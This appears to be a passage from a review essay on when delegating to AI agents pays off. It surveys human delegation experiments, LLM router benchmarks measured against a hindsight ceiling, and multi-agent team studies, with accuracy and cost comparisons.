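Experiments in which delegating is clearly beneficial provide better evidence on delegation. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) had 330 Prolific participants judge skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews. For each of 30 decisions, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems, whose answer they could not override. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. The researchers expected participants to be right about 55% of the time on their own.

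One group of 30 had full information and could always identify a good system. They still handed over only 57.7% of their decisions and earned about a fifth less than they would have by handing over all of them.

The other participants saw either nothing about the systems or only an accuracy label, which some bad systems also had. They handed over about 60% of decisions when seven of the ten systems were good, and about a third when only one was good. A system picked at random would have been right 67.5% of the time in the first case and 22.5% in the second, so people responded to the quality of the systems, but not nearly enough. The labels helped them avoid bad systems but didn't make them hand over more often. When bad systems were rare, the share of handovers that went to a bad system fell from 32.1% without labels to 5.5% with them.

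Slow learning may be part of the reason. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants who thought the AI more accurate were more likely to delegate to it, but they revised that belief only about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. An orchestrator that counts results does not have this problem. An older experiment also suggests that the user should not make the choice. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) found that people delegated badly in a classification task, and that people and an AI together could outperform the AI alone only when the AI decided which cases to pass to the people.

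Experienced people can do better, especially if they see the AI's answer before committing. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with AI agents. In one part of the game, a team could either let its AIs answer on their own or mute them, which is similar to a choice under lock-in. Eight of the nine teams gained by muting, and teams achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight, although they chose the best moment only 9% of the time.

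In another part, teams gave their own answer, saw the answers of two AIs and then made a final decision. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI was right 59.4% of the time. Always picking the better of the two AIs for each question would have given 77.6%, and the teams' final answers reached 81.7%. The gain was this large partly because the organisers had commissioned questions on which people and AIs would fail in different places. Agreement also easily misled the teams. In the published version of the paper, Gor and colleagues report that when one AI shared a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 60.7% of the time.

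Bhatt and colleagues' own results weakly support the same conclusion. Removing lock-in raised accuracy under free choice from 58.08% to 61.58%, but this gain of 3.5 percentage points is smaller than its standard error of about 5 points.

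## Measurements on language models: routers and multi-agent teams

A router is software that does the job Bhatt and colleagues describe by sending each query to one of several language models. Researchers have tested routers on far more questions than an experiment with people could cover, so these tests give a better idea of how much choosing among agents can help.

### Routers and the best single model

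*LLMRouterBench*, a benchmark from January 2026, contains about 400,000 graded answers from 33 models on 21 datasets. One part uses 20 small models and 15 datasets, and the other uses 13 flagship models and 10 datasets. The datasets cover subjects as varied as competition mathematics, medical exams and emotions in dialogue, and each can serve as a region. Routers are trained on 70% of the questions. The table gives the average accuracy on the remaining 30%, in percent, with every dataset weighted equally.

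| | Small models | Flagship models |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.79 | 53.45 |
| Best single model | 68.01 | 65.96 |
| Best router | 71.94 | 68.58 |
| Best model for each dataset | 73.10 | 69.16 |
| Best model for each question, in hindsight | 91.64 | 85.66 |

For the small models, appropriateness is 73.10/48.79, or about 1.50, so routing by dataset could improve accuracy by 50% over choosing a model at random. Most of that gain comes from finding the best single model, Qwen3-8B. Switching between models improves accuracy over Qwen3-8B by at most 7% (73.10/68.01 is about 1.07), and the best router improved it by 6%.

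A router can improve on Qwen3-8B because other models do better on some tasks. On one dataset of short programming problems, Qwen3-8B solved 55%, compared with 76% for a model specialised in code. But the router has to identify such tasks without sending others to models that do worse on them. One of the five routers in this part of the benchmark scored 61.33%, almost seven points lower than using Qwen3-8B for everything.

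For the flagship models, appropriateness is 1.29 and the gain over the best single model, OpenAI's GPT-5, is 1.05. GPT-5 led on seven of the ten datasets. More than half of the possible gain comes from one of the other three, SWE-bench, which tests models on fixing bugs in real software. GPT-5 solved 17% of the SWE-bench tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 35%. Without SWE-bench, the gain would be 1.02.

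The cost savings are more impressive. The best router, Avengers-Pro, could match GPT-5's accuracy at 31.7% lower cost, or beat it by 4% at about the same cost. It groups similar questions into 64 clusters and chooses a model for each cluster based on past results and prices, which is similar to the framework's use of regions. But three of the six routers never matched GPT-5. One was the commercial router from OpenRouter, which sells access to many models. It scored lower than picking at random among the 13 flagship models, even though its own, larger pool included GPT-5.

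### Why routers stay far below the hindsight ceiling

In the last row of the table, every question is its own region. If a router could reach this upper bound, the gain over the best single small model would be 1.35 instead of 1.07.

No known router comes close to the ceiling. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The top five methods were only 0.22 percentage points apart on average, but even the best configurations were 10.6 to 29.4 points below the ceiling. A simple method that looks up similar past questions and picks the model that did best on them was among the leaders on every benchmark.

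Lu and colleagues argue that routers learn which models are good overall, but not which model will get a particular question right. They call a question hard if no more than about 30% of the models answer it correctly. Hard questions make up 8.5% to 43% of each benchmark but account for 53% to 81% of the routers' shortfall. On these questions, routers keep picking the strongest models overall, although the correct answers come from a wider range of models. Two good routers can disagree on up to 70% of questions and still have nearly the same accuracy, because they get about the same number of the disputed questions right.

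Lu and colleagues increased the training set from 23,000 to 302,000 questions, used a larger model to represent the questions, and trained that model specifically for routing. Together these changes raised the average accuracy of eight routers by only 1.24 points, which left it 13.3 points below the ceiling. Lu and colleagues suggest that routers may need access to the start of a model's answer before selecting that model.

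A router that sees only the question probably cannot reach the full ceiling. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) distinguishes the gain possible with every model's result already in hand from the gain possible with the question alone. With eight small models, the best router that used only the question closed between 7.5% and 14.4% of the gap to the ceiling, depending on the benchmark.

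Lucky guesses are one reason for the difference, because the ceiling counts a question as solved if any model gets it right. If eight models guessed independently on a question with four options, at least one would be right 90% of the time. On MMLU, which Bhatt and colleagues also used, Shihab and colleagues report a ceiling of 91.3%, while the best single model scored 60.7%. Real models do better than guessing and often make the same mistakes, so luck doesn't explain the whole gap. But no router can close the part due to luck, because it can't predict which model will guess right.

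To check for one kind of luck, Lu and colleagues had each model answer ten times and took the majority result. The ceiling on one benchmark fell by only one point. This rules out much of the effect of variation between attempts, but a model could still make the same lucky guess every time.

### A fixed choice among recent models

Lee tested 14 models available in August 2026, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 294 questions. The questions cover seven task types in Korean, English and Hindi, with 14 questions for each combination of task type and language. Every model answered every question twice, and Lee counted a question as correct only if both answers were right.

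Lee then assigned one fixed model to each of the 21 combinations in a table. The table got 262 questions right for $3.33, while the best single model, Claude Opus 5, got 245 right for $7.69. The gain is again 1.07. Choosing models only for accuracy would give 266 correct answers by task type alone and 268 by task type and language, and the hindsight ceiling is 274. Lee's table gets fewer right because it uses a cheaper model in several places where the more expensive one was not ahead in both runs.

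The accuracy gain is less certain than it looks, because Lee chose the models and scored the table on the same questions. With 14 models and only 14 questions per combination, some model will usually do well by chance. If every model were right 85% of the time on every question, with independent errors, picking the top scorer in each combination would appear to give about 289 correct answers, but any fixed choice would average 250 on new questions. Real models make some of the same errors, so the actual overestimate is smaller, but it could still account for much of the 17-question lead.

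When Lee repeated the test with identical settings, 5.37% of the model-question results changed between right and wrong. The best single model also depends on the scoring rule, and five different models came first under at least one rule.

The cost saving is more convincing. One entry, Claude Fable 5 for coding questions in Korean, accounts for 88% of the table's cost. Sending all coding questions to the cheaper Grok 4.3 instead gives 259 correct answers for $0.51, about a fifteenth of what Claude Opus 5 costs. A user would probably be happy with that even if the true accuracy were somewhat lower than Claude Opus 5's.

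### Multi-agent teams

The framework of Bhatt and colleagues does not cover multi-agent teams, in which agents divide a task or exchange messages.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using nine models and six benchmarks. Teams and single agents had the same computing budget. The table shows average success rates, in percent, for single agents and for centralised teams, in which a coordinator assigns work to the others.

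| | Single agent | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 |
| Web browsing | 31.8 | 31.9 |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | 27.8 |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2 | 50.6 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | 28.2 |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | 62.1 |

The financial questions split naturally into parts. One agent can read the news while another studies company filings, and the coordinator combines what they find. The Minecraft tasks are short sequences in which each step depends on the one before. A single agent looks up a recipe, moves the materials and crafts the object, while a team uses much of its budget on messages about these three steps. Teams whose agents worked separately did even worse on these tasks, with a success rate of 17.0%.

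Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents stops paying once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The figure comes from a regression in which the effect of more agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × single-agent success rate

with the success rate measured in standard deviations from its mean. The effect is zero at 0.040/0.236, or 0.17 standard deviations above the mean, which corresponds to about 45%.

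This is a weak basis for a precise threshold. The 0.040 does not differ significantly from zero (p = 0.487), and its 95% confidence interval alone allows a crossing point anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the mean to 0.66 above it. The negative coefficient, which implies that stronger agents gain less from a team, has better support (p = 0.004). But it is no longer significant after a stricter correction, as Yang and Shi (2026) point out in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*. The command-line tasks also fit the rule poorly, because single agents scored well below 45% and centralised teams still did worse than them.

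### Two newer tests of teams

Two studies from October 2026 examine whether weaker agents gain more from teams. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 1,514 tasks that require finding answers in files, databases, documents and the web. In their teams, a planner splits the question among specialists and a verifier checks the results. The researchers compared the teams' gains with the strength of the single agent but did not test the 45% figure directly.

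| | Success rate alone (%) | Change with a team (points) | Cost with a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Astra | 61–70 | −5.0 | 1.7 times |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 | 21 | +22.8 | 4.0 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.7-Flash | 15–25 | +1.8 | 2.3 times |

The direction of the effects agrees with the 45% rule, but a low success rate doesn't guarantee a large gain from a team. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash started at about the same level, yet a team added 35 points for GPT-5.5 and less than one for Gemini. Sourati and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' behavior. GPT-5.5 often answered without looking at the data, and the planner made it look. Gemini already looked at the data but stopped too early or repeated itself. Extra computing doesn't explain most of GPT-5.5's gain, since a single agent required to use as many calls as a team closed at most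 37% of the gap.

The three strongest models already checked their sources, so a team added little. The team's verifier also approved 87% of their wrong answers, which gave false confidence in those answers.

Yang and Shi tested the 45% rule directly in customer service, with about 7,950 simulated conversations about flights, shopping and phone problems. They compared a single agent with a team of three, all running on the same model. One agent in the team planned and talked to the customer, one used the database and one advised on company policy. Across 12 combinations of model and subject, the team's success rate was 28 percentage points lower on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 12 to 44 points lower. The rule predicted that the team would win in two of the combinations, but the team lost those by 13 and 22 points. Without a token limit, the team at best matched the single agent's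 success rate, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

This team's design was partly to blame. The planning agent never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and about three quarters of its orders to change something were not carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi had committed in advance to fixing such a fault and rerunning the study, but tried the fix only on a small scale. The results are good evidence against assuming that the 45% rule applies everywhere, but weak evidence against better-designed teams in customer service.

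### What the team results mean for the framework

The router results are directly relevant to the condition for beating the best single agent, because they measure how much different models lead on different tasks. The teams in these three studies consist of copies of one model or of closely matched agents, so their benefits come mainly from dividing and checking work rather than from differences between models. The framework predicts no gain from equally accurate agents, yet centralised teams did far better than single agents at financial analysis.

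The framework can still help a user decide when to use a team, if the whole team counts as one agent. In the table from Kim and colleagues, single agents average 45.5% and centralised teams 44.0% across six equally weighted benchmarks. Using whichever is better on each benchmark raises the average to 50.2%, which is 1.10 times the single-agent average. Almost all of the gain comes from financial analysis, so on these figures a user with no such tasks could ignore the team.

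### When one model leads everywhere

Better models make switching less valuable in tests like the one Bhatt and colleagues ran, where the AI agent was right only about half the time. In *LLMRouterBench*, GPT-5, a model from 2025, correctly answered 88% of the questions from AIME, a much harder mathematics competition.

Suppose a current model is right 95% of the time at every level, and the only other agent is the average participant, who was right 59.25% of the time. The model then has a dominant profile. Appropriateness is still 0.95/0.77, or about 1.23, because a random orchestrator would give half of the questions to the person and be right only about 77% of the time. But the gain over the best single agent is exactly 1, so orchestration is no more accurate than using the model alone.

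Cost can still be a reason. On Lee's grade-school mathematics questions in Korean, GPT-5.6 Luna got all 14 right and DeepSeek V4 Flash got 13. Lee chose DeepSeek, which cost about 40% as much, because Luna's one-question lead did not hold up in both runs. Constraints can be a reason too, for example if a company does not allow its data to leave its own computers and the best model runs only on someone else's.

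Even among strong models, however, one model does not yet always dominate the others. In Lee's test, choosing a model by task type missed eight questions that another model could have answered, seven of them about coding. For difficult programming, a second model may still be worth having for its accuracy as well as its price.
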